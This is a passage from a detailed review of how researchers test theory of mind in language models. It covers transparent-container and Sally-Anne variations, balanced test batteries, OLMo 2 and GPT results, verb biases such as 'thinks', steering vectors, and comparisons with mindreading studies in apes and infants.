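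Hu and colleagues recommend that researchers list the extra demands of a task and add control conditions for them. For the transparent bag, one such control would describe the plastic as opaque and change nothing else. The story would be just as long and would draw just as much attention to the plastic, but the right answer would go back to "chocolate". A model that answers "popcorn" to the transparent version and "chocolate" to the opaque one must be using what the sentence about the plastic means.

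### Finding the step that fails

Another way to measure the demands is to remove them one at a time. *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL* (Pi, Vadaparty and colleagues, 2024) did this with 14 of Shapira and colleagues' stories about transparent containers. In one, Anna finds a transparent container of ice cream labelled "jam". She reads the label and is delighted, and the model has to say what she loves eating. Each new version of a story spells out one more step between the container and the character's belief. The researchers sampled 20 answers per story from 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

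| Version | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| The container is transparent | 22% | 20% |
| "See-through" replaces "transparent" | 19% | 20% |
| Anyone can see inside | 19% | 20% |
| Anna reads the label, then looks at the container | 37% | 40% |
| She also recognises what is inside | 54% | 90% |
| She instead recognises what the label says | not tested | 27% |
| She instead visualises what is inside | not tested | 56% |

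Explaining transparency made no difference, so the models are unlikely to have failed because they lacked knowledge of physics. Adding that Anna looks at the container helped a little, and adding that she recognises the contents helped GPT-4 much more. The last two rows test simpler explanations of this larger gain. The version in which she recognises the label is just as long and puts as much text between the label and the question, but GPT-4 scored only 27% on it. Visualising is also a mental state, so if any mention of Anna's mind were enough, the visualising version should have helped as much as the one about recognising the contents, but it produced about half the gain.

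Pi and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 did more than match patterns but lacked a robust theory of mind. The first conclusion seems right, because the new versions resemble the familiar story no more closely than the failed ones do. But the correct answer is still what is really in the container, and a sentence about recognising "what is inside" may just direct the model to the contents. One could check this by adding a similar sentence about someone other than Anna. If a shopkeeper recognises what is inside an opaque container and Anna never looks, the answer should stay "jam".

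The result also complicates the objection about auxiliary demands. Knowing that someone who looks at ice cream will recognise it, and will then believe that it is ice cream, requires knowledge about minds, not just the physics of light passing through clear plastic. If mindreading includes working out what an agent perceives, GPT-4 failed at part of mindreading. It may still have been able to reason from a belief once it had one.

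### Reasoning models on the same alterations

Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before they answer. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn, January 2026) reports how GPT-5, Claude, DeepSeek R1 and Grok-3-mini did on Ullman's alterations. Newer models may have seen Ullman's stories in training, so the researchers wrote a new story for each alteration. They scored each model on two questions about each of seven stories. Full marks required a correct answer with correct reasoning, and a model could get half marks by correcting itself afterwards.

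Most of the alterations that had defeated GPT-3.5 no longer caused much trouble. Excluding the two transfer stories in which the object is in plain view, Claude got full marks on all ten remaining questions, and the other three models scored between 8.5 and 9 out of 10. GPT-5 got no marks for one question about which way a driver will turn at a road sign he can't read. The story gives no basis for predicting which way he will go.

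With its reasoning switched off, Claude scored 7 out of 10. In one story, Jake puts toys in a shoe box and labels it "nike shoes" himself. Claude first answered that Jake believes the box contains shoes because the label would override his memory. When the researchers asked why, it changed its answer, and they gave it half marks. Half marks is generous, since asking "why?" can suggest that the answer was wrong.

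The results were very different for the two stories that kept the object in plain view. In one, Adu puts a flower in a transparent bag of water and Lin later moves it to an aquarium. In the other, Lin moves the flower from the top of a chest to the top of a suitcase. Every model scored zero on both, except that GPT-5 got half marks on the aquarium story. In the summary of its reasoning about the suitcase story, Claude called the story a classic false-belief task and did not mention that Adu might see the flower.

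This looks like recall of the memorised story, but the same models got full marks on a story with the same characters, flower, suitcase and chest in which Lin phones Adu. De Haan and colleagues suggest that the difficult stories require the reader to picture the room, which comes naturally to people but takes a language model many steps. That may be part of the explanation, but Claude, GPT-5 and R1 also got full marks on a test with a see-through shoe box, so they can at least sometimes take transparency into account when working out what a character believes.

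The wording of the stories may matter more. The shoe-box story mentions that you can see what is inside, while the flower stories leave the reader to infer it. The flower stories also keep a sentence from the original, that Adu "doesn't know what happened in the room when he was away". And the suitcase story leaves out Ullman's sentence in which the character looks around the room. Without it, "Adu will look for the flower on the" could describe where he plans to look as he comes through the door. On that reading, "chest" is a sensible answer, and some people would probably give it. Testing human readers on a version that restores the missing sentence and removes the leftover one would show how much of the failure is due to the models.

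Models may also be biased towards attributing false beliefs in general. De Haan and colleagues reprint other researchers' scores on a reworded set of Sally-Anne stories. OpenAI's o1-preview, from 2024, answered 100% of the false-belief questions correctly but only 36% of the true-belief ones. For o3-mini, from early 2025, more reasoning effort raised the false-belief score from 62.5% to 99.5% and lowered the true-belief score from 65.5% to 28.5%. Longer reasoning doesn't always strengthen the bias, though, as the full o1 model's true-belief score rose from 37% at low effort to 49% at high effort.

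The 2026 results use one story per alteration, so they can show that a model sometimes fails but not how often. GPT-5 is also well behind the frontier models of late 2026, so we can't infer from its zeros on the suitcase how those models would answer.

### Two characters who know different things

The last row of Ullman's table avoids most of the auxiliary demands. It needs no physics and hardly any new text, because the question is just about Mark instead of John. Mark put the cat in the box, so he knows it's there. A model that has learned to pick the wrong location will say that he, too, will look in the basket. In Shapira and colleagues' larger test, GPT-4 got 68.8% of such questions right and text-davinci-002 got 93.8%. Ullman's own version is flawed because it brings both men back into the room and adds that they don't know what happened while they were away, which may suggest that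 Mark doesn't know where the cat is either.

*Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models* (June 2026) repeated the test with the 192 passages from 2022 and without that sentence. In one passage, David stores some wine in the garage and goes out for snacks. Marta moves the wine to the fridge, either while he is away or earlier, while he watches. The original passage ends with a sentence about David. The study replaced his name with Marta's and changed nothing else, so the passage ends with "Marta thinks the wine is in the" or "Marta goes to get the wine from the".

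The right answer is now "fridge" in every version, regardless of what David saw. If a model's answers about Marta change with David's knowledge, the model isn't fully separating the two characters' beliefs.

The researchers concentrated on OLMo 2 13B, an open model with 13 billion parameters that is among the best on the original passages. They tested it after its main training on text but before any training to follow instructions. After "Marta thinks", it gave the start location a higher probability on average than the end location. Among the other models, only Pythia 14M, with 14 million parameters, made the same mistake. OLMo also leaned further towards the start location when David had missed the move, although this didn't change what Marta knew.

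The researchers measured the two effects with a regression on the log odds of the start location, controlling for the order in which each passage mentions the two places. The coefficient was −1.35 for David's knowledge state and −3.19 for the wording of the last sentence, both with a standard error of 0.247. The logarithms are base 2, so the first effect changes the odds by a factor of about 2.5 (2^1.35) and the second by a factor of about 9 (2^3.19). According to the paper's text, David's ignorance and the word "thinks" both make the start location more likely. Given the baselines that the paper names (true belief and no "thinks"), both coefficients should then be positive, not negative, so their sizes are safer to rely on than their signs.

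OLMo could usually name Marta as the person who moved the wine, so it had kept track of the plot. Its answers are consistent with a model that registers someone's mistake without firmly linking it to David. They are also consistent with a softened version of the absence rule, in which anyone's absence during the move makes the start location a more likely answer.

This matters for how we read the original test, in which a shift in the log odds with David's knowledge counts as evidence that the model is sensitive to his beliefs. Some of that shift may have nothing to do with David in particular. The remedy is to subtract:

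shift specific to David = shift when the question is about David − shift when it is about Marta

If David's ignorance moved the log odds by 2.5 (a made-up figure) in questions about David and by 1.35 in questions about Marta, only 1.15 would be specific to him. Interference between characters would not explain that 1.15, so the model could still be tracking beliefs to some extent. Human readers' answers about Marta would show how much interference is normal.

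Having a character watch unseen would further separate the explanations. Suppose David leaves the house but, through the window, sees Marta moving the wine without her noticing him. The researcher asks where David will look and where Marta thinks he will look. David knows the wine is in the fridge, but Marta assumes he still believes it is in the garage. A model that reports the facts answers "fridge" both times, and one that repeats the memorised story answers "garage" both times. Only a model that distinguishes the two points of view should answer "fridge" and then "garage".

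The window is itself a hint, because writers usually have a reason to mention someone looking through one. A matched version could have David look through the same window and find the curtains closed, which would make "garage" the right answer to both questions. The question about Marta's view of David is harder than an ordinary belief question, so a wrong answer to it would be less informative than a right one.

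### From who saw what to who believes what

All of these designs use a model's final answer to judge whether it worked out what a character perceived. Jung, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Perceptions to Beliefs*, asked models directly. They used ToMi, a benchmark of short Sally-Anne stories, and FANToM, a benchmark of conversations that people leave and rejoin. In the first test, a model had to list who perceived each sentence or remark. In the second, they gave the model the correct list and asked the usual questions about beliefs. If a model fails those questions only because it can't tell who perceived what, it should succeed in the second test.

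Jung and colleagues tested eight models from 2023 and 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Sonnet. On average, the models identified the right perceivers for 78% of the sentences in the stories and 93% of the remarks in the conversations, with little difference between true-belief and false-belief versions for most models. The models were much worse at answering questions about false beliefs, and giving them the correct perceivers hardly helped. Jung and colleagues conclude that the models could track who perceived what but had trouble inferring beliefs from it.

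The high scores in the first test call for some caution. In the ToMi stories, everyone in the room perceives everything that happens there, so a model can identify the perceivers by tracking who has come in and who has left, without understanding seeing. The stories include nothing like a transparent box. A model that labels 78% of the sentences correctly may also still mislabel the one in which the object moves, which the belief question depends on. The second test is stronger evidence because the list of perceivers is correct by design, so any remaining mistakes must come from a later step.

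This seems to conflict with the SCALPEL result, where adding one sentence about recognising the contents raised GPT-4's score from 20% to 90%, but the tasks differ. Anna's belief about the transparent container is true, so once the model connects her with the contents, it can name them. In a false-belief story, the model has to ignore the object's current location and answer with the earlier one. Jung and colleagues found that the models were poor at suppressing such irrelevant information.

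They also built a method that avoids the problem. The model first lists who perceived each sentence, a simple program then deletes every sentence the character in question did not perceive, and the model answers from what is left. Its scores rose, especially on false beliefs. But after the deletion, the text about Sally contains only the marble going into her basket, so the model can answer "basket" just by reporting where the text puts the marble. It no longer has to represent a belief that differs from the facts, because the program has removed the conflicting fact.

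## Separating what a character saw from how the story is worded

A researcher can't change what a character saw without also changing the text. If David watches Marta move the wine, the passage needs a sentence that mentions him watching, and the move comes at a different point than it does when he is out. A model that answers the two versions differently may be reacting to the wording. One remedy is balancing, in which researchers list the features of the text that might give away the answer and write passages covering every combination of them, so that no listed feature goes with one answer more often than the other.

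### Sixteen versions of one story

Trott and colleagues built their 2022 battery this way. It has 12 scenarios, each of which varies in four respects with two settings apiece. That makes 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 versions per scenario and 192 passages in total. In the scenario about the wine, David stores it in the garage and Marta later moves it to the fridge:

| What varies | One setting | The other setting |
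|---|---|---|
| Knowledge state | David is out buying snacks when Marta moves the wine | David watches her move it, then goes out |
| Knowledge cue | "David thinks the wine is in the" | "David goes to get the wine from the" |
| Place mentioned first | He stores the wine in the garage and takes a drink from the fridge | He takes a drink from the fridge and stores the wine in the garage |
| Place mentioned last | Marta moves it out of the garage and into the fridge | Marta moves it into the fridge from the garage |

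Only David's knowledge state affects the right answer, which is "garage" if he was out and "fridge" if he watched. His drink plays no part in the plot, but it lets the writers mention the fridge early and mention each place twice, so a rule that picks the more frequent word can't choose between them.

Each passage in which David was out is paired with one in which he watched. The two passages use the same verb and the same order of places but have opposite right answers. A rule based only on the verb and the order of places, however complicated, gives both passages the same answer, so it gets exactly one right. Across the 96 pairs, it scores 96 out of 192. A model that relies on general knowledge, such as that wine belongs in a fridge, gets the same score.

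Rules that all score 50% overall can still fail in different places:

| Rule | False belief, "thinks" | False belief, "goes to get" | True belief, "thinks" | True belief, "goes to get" | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name the place mentioned first | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Always name the start location | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| Always name the object's current location | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% | 50% |
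| After "thinks", name the place where the object is not; otherwise name the place where it is | 100% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Name the start location if the character was away during the move, and otherwise the end location | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Balancing a feature across conditions keeps a bias from skewing the overall result, but the model still has the bias. For GPT-3, mentioning the start location first multiplied the odds of that location by about 3.7 (a coefficient of 1.32 in log odds), and using "thinks" rather than "goes to get" multiplied them by about 19 (2.93). Because Trott and colleagues had balanced both features, they could measure these biases separately from the effect of what the character knew. That effect was stronger after "goes to get" than after "thinks", but it was reliable after both.

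The revised absence rule, in the last row of the table, passes everything. Balancing can't rule it out, because it does depend on the knowledge state. An even cruder rule of this kind would check only for the word "watches". That word appears in the true-belief passages about Sean, about David, and about a man called Ed whose keys Seana moves from the hall to the study, but not in their false-belief versions. If the other nine scenarios follow the same pattern, a model could score 100% with this rule. The battery has no version like Kosinski's phone call, which would exclude both rules.

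Some unbalanced words are less obvious. In the wine story, the sentence about Marta's decision opens with "However" only in the true-belief version. Kozachenko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Role of Linguistic Features in LLM Performance*, found that contrast markers lowered models' accuracy on theory-of-mind tasks by 5–9%, while knowledge verbs raised it by 4–10%. The "However" could therefore plausibly lower a model's accuracy on the true-belief half.

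The 192 passages are also versions of only 12 stories, so they are weaker evidence than 192 separate stories would be. Trott and colleagues allowed for this in their analysis by letting the effect of the knowledge state vary between stories.

### Forty-one models and 613 readers

In 2026, Trott and colleagues gave the battery to 41 open-weight models and fitted two regressions to each model's log odds. One regression included all four factors, and the other left out the knowledge state. If the first fitted clearly better, the model's probabilities depended on what the character knew, even after accounting for the verb and the order of places. After correcting for the 41 tests, they found that 14 models were sensitive to the knowledge state, and the probabilities of all 14 shifted in the right direction.

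Larger models were generally more accurate, by about eight percentage points for each tenfold increase in parameters, though the best model, OLMo 2 13B at 74.5%, was less than half the size of the largest OLMo 2. Seven further models, with up to 72 billion parameters, were all sensitive to the knowledge state and scored between 57.8% and 73.4%. No model had scored higher than GPT-3 on this battery, and people still scored higher than all the models.

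The human figure of 82.7% depends on which participants are included. In the 2022 study, 1,156 people recruited online each read one passage and completed its last sentence. Trott and colleagues kept 613. Most of the others had wrongly answered a question about where the object was at the start or the end. Without that filter, people who named one of the two locations were right 73.1% of the time, slightly less often than GPT-3. Three quarters of the wrong answers to the check questions named neither location, so many of these people probably weren't reading. But the filter also removes attentive readers who lost track of the plot. GPT-3 passed the same check on only 86% of the items, yet the researchers scored it on all of them. The gap between people and these models may therefore be smaller than eight points.

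Accuracy alone can't show whether a model and a person arrive at their answers from the same information. For this the researchers used the model's log odds to predict what people answered:

human answer ← model's log odds + verb + order of places + knowledge state

If people completed these sentences purely from patterns in language, and the model had learned those patterns perfectly, its log odds would already contain everything that drives people's answers. Adding the character's knowledge state would then not improve predictions of those answers. If adding it does help, people are using something about the character's knowledge that the model's probabilities lack.

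It helped for every model. The statistic that measures the improvement ranged from 123.6 to 195.4 across the 41 models, where about 3.8 would have been enough for significance at the usual 5% level. GPT-3 had failed the same kind of test. According to Jones, Trott and Bergen, in *Comparing Humans and Large Language Models on an Experimental Protocol Inventory* (2024), the statistic for the knowledge state's effect on human answers was 31.7 before they took GPT-3's log odds into account and 30.4 afterwards. (The later analysis treats differences between scenarios more simply, so its larger values don't mean that the open models did worse.)

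This is good evidence that these models fall short of people, but weaker evidence that people need something beyond language. The best model's log odds explained only 26% of the variation in people's answers between passages. With a predictor that noisy, the knowledge state would still explain some of the remaining variation even if people relied on language statistics alone. Trott and colleagues accordingly limit their conclusion to the language statistics these particular models capture.

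Reading "thinks" instead of an action multiplied people's odds of naming the start location by about 2.8, an effect of 1.02 in log odds. The median effect among the 41 models was 1.08, and the human effect fell at the 49th percentile of the models' effects. The effect of what the character saw was larger in people than in any of the models. Training on text is therefore enough to produce a human-sized effect of "thinks", but in this sample it wasn't enough to produce a human-sized effect of what the character saw.

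Their explanation is that the two effects are of different kinds. A model can learn the association between "thinks" and doubt from the words that appear near "thinks", but a reader has to work out what David knows about the wine from who was where and when. That seems plausible, although an effect of the same size in models and people doesn't prove that the cause is the same. A model could lean towards the start location after "thinks" for reasons unrelated to why people do.

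### Rising on one half, falling on the other

*Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models*, by Tom Kouwenhoven, Michiel van der Meer and Max van Duijn, tests 17 open-weight models with up to 70 billion parameters. As the models got larger, their scores rose on false-belief passages but fell on true-belief passages, so testing only false beliefs would have shown steady improvement.

The verb explains much of this. Models did better on false beliefs and worse on true ones after "thinks", and the reverse after "goes to get". Kouwenhoven and colleagues call this a crossover. The start location is the right answer on every false-belief passage and the wrong one on every true-belief passage, so anything that pushes a model towards the start location raises its false-belief score and lowers its true-belief score. A stronger tendency to name the start location after "thinks" is enough to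 produce the whole pattern. The 2026 paper by Trott and colleagues describes the same tendency by counting how often models name the start location, whereas Kouwenhoven and colleagues count correct answers.

They also compared models at different stages of training. Training to follow instructions reduced the difficulty with false beliefs after "goes to get", while training for reasoning increased it and also lowered true-belief scores. But the researchers read off the probabilities of the two locations directly after the passage, so the reasoning models could not write out their reasoning before answering, as they are trained to do. The result therefore does not establish that reasoning harms mindreading.

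### Four scores behind one average

OLMo 2 32B, the largest model in its series, shows what an overall score can hide. At the end of pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns to predict text, it had these scores:

| | "thinks" | "goes to get" |
|---|---|---|
| False belief | 0.979 (47 of 48) | 0.833 (40 of 48) |
| True belief | 0.354 (17 of 48) | 0.750 (36 of 48) |

The combined score is 140 of 192, or 73%, which looks respectable, close to GPT-3's and not far below people's. The model would have scored 98% on a test made up only of false-belief stories ending in "thinks", and below chance on one made up only of true-belief stories with the same ending.

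Joint scoring counts a pair of passages as correct only if the model gets both right. In 48 pairs, the passages end in "thinks" and differ only in what the character saw. The model missed just one of the false-belief passages, so it must have got both passages right in 16 or 17 of these pairs, or 33% to 35%. Guessing would give 25%. For the pairs with "goes to get", the joint score must be between 58% and 75%. Kouwenhoven and colleagues also use a strict score, but it requires a right answer after both verbs and scores true and false beliefs separately. It checks the influence of the verb well, but it doesn't catch a model that always names the start location, which would get a perfect strict score on false beliefs.

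It would be a mistake to read 0.354 as a sign that the model ignores what the character knows. Converting the scores into how often the model named the start location gives a clearer picture, and the smaller OLMo 2 models are worth including:

| Model | "thinks", character missed the move | "thinks", character watched | "goes to get", character missed the move | "goes to get", character watched |
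|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 29% | 25% | 25% | 23% |
| 7B | 56% | 31% | 4% | 0% |
| 13B | 94% | 81% | 54% | 10% |
| 32B | 98% | 65% | 83% | 25% |
| Perfect belief tracking | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

The smallest model names the object's current location about three times out of four, whatever happens in the story. The 7B model almost never names the start location after "goes to get", so its perfect score on true-belief passages with that verb is little evidence that it tracks what the character saw. The 13B model leans heavily towards the start location after "thinks". The 32B model's answers depend on the verb, but what the character saw also affects them after both verbs.

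The model's log odds of choosing the start location were higher when the character missed the move than when he watched it, by ln(47/1) − ln(31/17), or about 3.2, after "thinks", and by ln(40/8) − ln(12/36), or about 2.7, after "goes to get". Replacing "goes to get" with "thinks" added about 2.2 when he had missed the move and 1.7 when he had watched it. The 3.2 and the 2.2 are rough because both depend on a single wrong answer. Still, the effects of the knowledge state and the verb seem to add, with the first contributing about 3 and the second about 2. The simple "thinks" rule can't produce the effect of the knowledge state. Mindreading with an added bias could, and so could the revised absence rule with the same bias.

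The lean towards the start location also complicates claims about when models learn to track beliefs. *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models*, by Rivière, Jones and Trott, follows OLMo 2 13B through pretraining. Near the end, the model's accuracy rose suddenly on false-belief items worded with "goes to get" while falling on true-belief items worded with "thinks". A stronger lean would produce both changes, whereas a better grasp of who knows what should have raised both scores.

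### Three figures for OLMo 2 13B

The three 2026 papers report quite different scores for this model on the same 192 passages. They tested checkpoints (saved copies) from different points in its training and didn't all compute the probabilities in the same way.

| Paper | Version of the model | Scoring | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trott and colleagues | Released base and instruction-tuned versions | Sum of the log probabilities of a location's tokens | 74.5% |
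| Kouwenhoven and colleagues | Last checkpoint of pretraining | Probability of the location as a complete word | 64% |
| Rivière and colleagues | Average over checkpoints from the first stage of pretraining | Probability of the start token against the end token | 56% |

The lowest figure is so low because it includes many early checkpoints, when the model had learned hardly anything about the task, so it doesn't measure the finished model's ability.

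The ten-point difference between the other two is harder to explain. One possible explanation is the correction for complete words. Ed's keys start out in the hall, and some tokenisers may split "hallway" into "hall" and "way". The probability of the token "hall" then includes cases where the model would go on to complete "hallway". Suppose "hall" gets 0.30 and "study" 0.20, but half the time "hall" would continue as "hallway". The plain method predicts "hall", while the corrected method lowers the probability of "hall" to 0.15 and predicts "study".

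The other possible explanation is the training between the last pretraining checkpoint and the released model. Kouwenhoven and colleagues saw no clear change on the battery over the middle phase of training, which suggests the scoring method is the cause. Running both scoring methods on the same checkpoint would settle the question. Until then, a difference of a few points between two models tested in different papers means very little.

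### Why "thinks" suggests a mistake

Linguists have an account of the verb effect that doesn't involve language models. A speaker who is sure that Bo went to the store would normally say "Alex knows that Bo went to the store". Saying "Alex thinks that Bo went to the store" hints that the stronger verb wouldn't be right, and so weakly implies that Bo did not go. This is called an anti-presupposition, and both Trott and colleagues and Kouwenhoven and colleagues offer it as a likely source of the effect.

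This explanation fits the battery well. In the true-belief version, the narrator has just described how David watched the wine go into the fridge. Continuing with "David thinks the wine is in the fridge" sounds odd because everyone already agrees that it is there. Replacing "fridge" with "garage" makes the sentence sound natural again, but implies that David forgot what he saw. Schidelko and Rakoczy describe a similar difficulty in children, who suspect a trick when an adult asks about a belief that is obviously true.

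On this account, a reader who leans towards "garage" may be reasoning about minds, including the narrator's. Bayes' rule shows how large the lean should be:

odds that David is wrong = odds from the plot × p("thinks" | wrong) / p("thinks" | right)

Suppose a reader who has followed the plot puts the odds that David is wrong at 1 to 19, allowing for the chance that he forgot. If "thinks" multiplies the odds by 2.8, as it did for people's answers, they become 2.8 to 19, or a probability of about 13%. This reader takes the verb into account and still answers "fridge", so a verb effect as large as people's is compatible with mindreading.

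OLMo 2 32B, by contrast, wrongly named the start location in 65% of the true-belief passages with "thinks", and its counts suggest two reasons. The plot constrained it much less than it would constrain a careful reader, since its odds of making this error were 1 to 3 even after "goes to get". "Thinks" then multiplied those odds by about 5.5, twice the factor for humans. The 13B model's lean towards the start location after "Marta thinks" is even harder to explain as sensible reading, because Marta moved the wine herself.

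One way to test this would be to make it clearer in the story that David knows where the wine is. He could help Marta carry it to the fridge and put it on the shelf himself. The word "thinks" should then have almost no effect on the answer of a reader who weighs the verb against the evidence. A model that has simply learned to contradict the facts after "thinks" should still name the garage.

Another weakness of the comparison is that "goes to get the wine from the" isn't neutral either. People normally get things from where they are, so this phrase may bias the model towards the fridge, just as "thinks" biases it towards the garage. With only two wordings, the battery can measure the difference in results but can't show which wording causes it. Replacing "thinks" with "knows" would not help, because on a false-belief passage no completion of "David knows the wine is in the" would be both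 true and faithful to what he believes. "The first place David checks is the" might be closer to neutral. Kouwenhoven and colleagues acknowledge that their conclusion rests on two verbs and suggest adding others, such as "believe" and "assume".

### Adding and subtracting the verb

Kouwenhoven and colleagues also tried to change the effect from inside a model. As a language model processes a text, each of its layers represents every token as a long list of numbers, called activations. They took pairs of passages that were identical except for the last sentence, one with "thinks" and one with "goes to get", and recorded the activations at the final token. They subtracted the "goes to get" activations from the "thinks" activations and called the result a think vector. Adding this vector to the activations for another passage should make the model respond as though the passage had ended in "thinks",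 and subtracting it should do the opposite.

They used OLMo 2 7B Instruct, which they chose because the verb affected it so strongly. For each scenario they computed the vector from the other eleven, so it could not carry information about, say, wine and garages. They tried layers 8 to 16 and found the largest effects at layers 10 to 12:

| Passage | Adding the vector | Subtracting the vector |
|---|---|---|
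| False belief, "goes to get" | Accuracy rose | Accuracy fell |
| False belief, "thinks" | Accuracy fell | Accuracy fell |
| True belief, "goes to get" | Accuracy fell | Accuracy rose |
| True belief, "thinks" | Little change | Accuracy rose |

Six of the eight results are consistent with the vector pushing the model towards the start location. The small change in the last row is less clear, and the drop after adding the vector to false-belief passages with "thinks" is the opposite of what such a push would cause. Kouwenhoven and colleagues suggest that these passages already have as much of the "thinks" signal as they can use, so adding more only disrupts the model. That may be right, but adding the vector might then disrupt the model on other passages too. Adding a random vector of the same length would show how much accuracy the model loses from disruption alone. Disruption would not easily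 explain the gains, however.

The experiment supports a causal claim about the verb, because a signal that differs between the two endings, and carries over from eleven scenarios to a twelfth, changes the model's answers. The name "think vector" is imprecise, since the subtraction also includes whatever "goes to get" contributes, with the sign reversed. The vector isn't a representation of David's belief either, because the two passages in each pair agree on what the character saw. A model could contain this vector whether or not it tracks beliefs.

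### Frontier models

All three 2026 papers on the battery used open-weight models with at most 72 billion parameters. Trott and colleagues left out closed models because their developers disclose too little about training to support conclusions about what can be learned from language. They think it plausible that closed models would score higher.

The nearest evidence about closed models comes from a different test, reported in the proceedings of the *2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2026). Models gave each of several containers a probability that a character would look there. GPT-5 put about 100% on the blue container, which fitted the character's belief, and nothing on the red one, where the object really was. This held in every condition and at low, medium and high reasoning effort. GPT-4o-mini put only 12–35% on blue. Unlike GPT-5, human adults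 were swayed by knowing the true location.

That shows GPT-5 was not just reporting the facts. But blue was the right answer throughout, so a model that always names the start location would have done equally well. OLMo 2 32B scored 91% on this false-belief half of the problem. The true-belief half matters even more for reasoning models because de Haan and colleagues observed that their reasoning sometimes identifies a story as a false-belief test, and a model that can identify the test may also have learned which answer usually passes it.

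The design does not require access to a model's probabilities. A researcher could ask a closed model where David thinks the wine is, let it reason, repeat each question many times and use the share of "garage" answers in place of the log odds. Changing the format probably matters little. When Trott and colleagues turned the passages into questions for 21 instruction-tuned models, average accuracy was 62%, compared with 59.4% for sentence completion. The scenarios would have to be new, since the old ones are public, and each would need all 16 versions.

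## Invented objects and unfamiliar worlds

New scenarios about wine and keys prevent a model from reciting a memorized passage, but it can still draw on its training in other ways. Its training data probably includes many stories with the same plot. It has also learned where people usually keep things, which is enough to get the right answer in the story by Hu and colleagues where Anne leaves her fork in the kitchen. Removing these advantages requires changing more than the wording.

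### Degrees of novelty

A story can be new in its wording, its objects, its plot or the way its characters find things out.

| What is new | Example | What no longer helps | What may still help |
|---|---|---|---|
| The wording | David's wine goes from the garage to the fridge, in place of Sally's marble | Memory of the exact text | The familiar plot, and facts about wine and fridges |
| The names and objects | Teb leaves his morlick in the brun, and Sal moves it to the haff | Facts about where things belong | The familiar plot |
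| The plot | Beth salts an apple while Diane watches in secret, and the question is whether Beth thinks Diane knows | Memory of how the usual plot ends | General rules about who was in the room |
| How people come to know things | The characters have no eyes and feel objects move through the floor | Rules about who was in the room | Rules that a model puts together from the story itself |

Made-up words aren't the only remedy for Anne's fork. A reversed copy like Kosinski's, in which she leaves it in the bedroom and Sally moves it to the kitchen, makes the usual place for forks the wrong answer. Let b be the model's lean towards the place where Anne left the fork, and k its lean towards kitchens:

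log odds of the start location, fork starts in the kitchen = b + k

log odds of the start location, fork starts in the bedroom = b − k

If a model's log odds are 2.0 in the first version and −1.0 with the rooms reversed, then b is 0.5 and k is 1.5, so the model gets the first version right mostly because of where forks belong. Reversing the rooms lets the researcher measure k, while replacing the fork and the rooms with made-up words should remove k and leave log odds of about 0.5. The researcher still needs true-belief controls, because b includes any general tendency to choose the start location.

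Made-up words can also introduce biases. A model may assign a higher probability to "brun" than to "haff" because of their spelling, so each word should be the start location in half of the stories.

### The argument from visible cues

The most radical of these steps is to change how characters come to know things, and the idea behind it comes from research on animals. *Animal mindreading* (Heyes, 2014) describes an experiment that Daniel Povinelli and his colleagues published in 1990, in which a chimpanzee had to find food under one of four cups with the help of two people. The Knower had been in the room when the food was hidden, and the Guesser came in afterwards. Each pointed to a cup, and two chimpanzees learned to choose the one the Knower pointed to.

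The chimpanzees might only have learned to follow whoever had been in the room. The researchers therefore ran a further test in which both people stayed and the Guesser had a bag over his head. Over 30 trials they again preferred the Knower, but in the first five they chose at chance. They had probably learned a second visible cue, the missing bag, by trial and error.

Povinelli later became one of the leading sceptics about mindreading in animals. The sceptics raise the logical problem, which is that an animal could have got any answer right by following a rule that predicts behaviour directly from visible cues, such as open eyes or a turned head. Perner proposed such a rule for the false-belief task, in which a person who is looking when an object is put in one place, but not when it is moved to another, will go to the first place. This is similar to the revised absence rule, except that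 it depends on whether the person was looking rather than whether they were present.

Heyes thinks such rules are too easy to invent, and most have no evidence behind them beyond the result they were invented to explain. She would rather test mindreading against processes that psychologists have already found in other settings. That is reasonable advice for language models too, since researchers have directly measured some of their biases, such as the bias after the word "thinks".

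### The goggles test

Heyes (1998), in *Theory of mind in nonhuman primates*, proposed an experiment that an animal can't pass using visible cues alone. As Lonardo, Putnik and colleagues (2024) describe it in *Dogs do not use their own experience with novel barriers*, the animal first tries two pairs of goggles that differ visibly only in colour. It can see through one pair but not the other. Then it meets someone wearing one of the pairs. The animal can't tell from the wearer's eyes whether they can see, and it has never watched anyone act in these goggles, so it can rely only on its own experience.

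Researchers first got this method to work with 18-month-olds, using blindfolds. Infants who had worn a trick blindfold they could see through followed a blindfolded adult's gaze to a toy more often than infants who had worn an ordinary one. Chimpanzees ignored the difference between see-through and opaque masks when following someone's gaze, but took it into account when stealing food.

In 2019, Kano, Krupenye and colleagues combined the idea with a false-belief test in *Great apes use self-experience to anticipate an agent's action*. They built two wheeled screens covered in white cloth that looked identical from a distance, but up close an ape could see through only one of them. Of the 47 apes, 23 got the opaque screen and 24 got the see-through one. An experimenter spent about five minutes showing each ape food and objects beside its screen and then behind it.

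The next day, after a short reminder, all the apes watched the same video:

1. An ape-like character called Kong hides an object in one of two boxes while a human actor watches.
2. The actor hides behind a white screen.
3. Kong moves the object to the second box, then takes it out and leaves with it.
4. The actor returns and reaches out between the two boxes for six seconds.

An ape that knows the screen as opaque should expect the actor to try the first box. An ape that knows it as see-through should think that he saw the object disappear, and so has no reason to expect him to try either box. An eye tracker recorded where the apes looked during the six seconds, and the researchers computed a score:

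score = (time on first box − time on second box) / (time on first box + time on second box)

The score runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no preference. It was reliably higher in the opaque group than in the see-through group (p = 0.033), and only the opaque group favoured the first box. Eleven apes in that group had not seen the same condition in an earlier study. Their mean score was 0.52, so on average they spent about 76% of their looking time on the first box.

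The experiment is clever, but its result is not very strong. The apes' first glances did not differ between the groups. Seventeen apes looked at neither box, which left 13 in one group and 17 in the other. The see-through group was predicted to show no preference, but bored apes would also show no preference, although Kano and colleagues checked that both groups had paid similar attention when the object moved.

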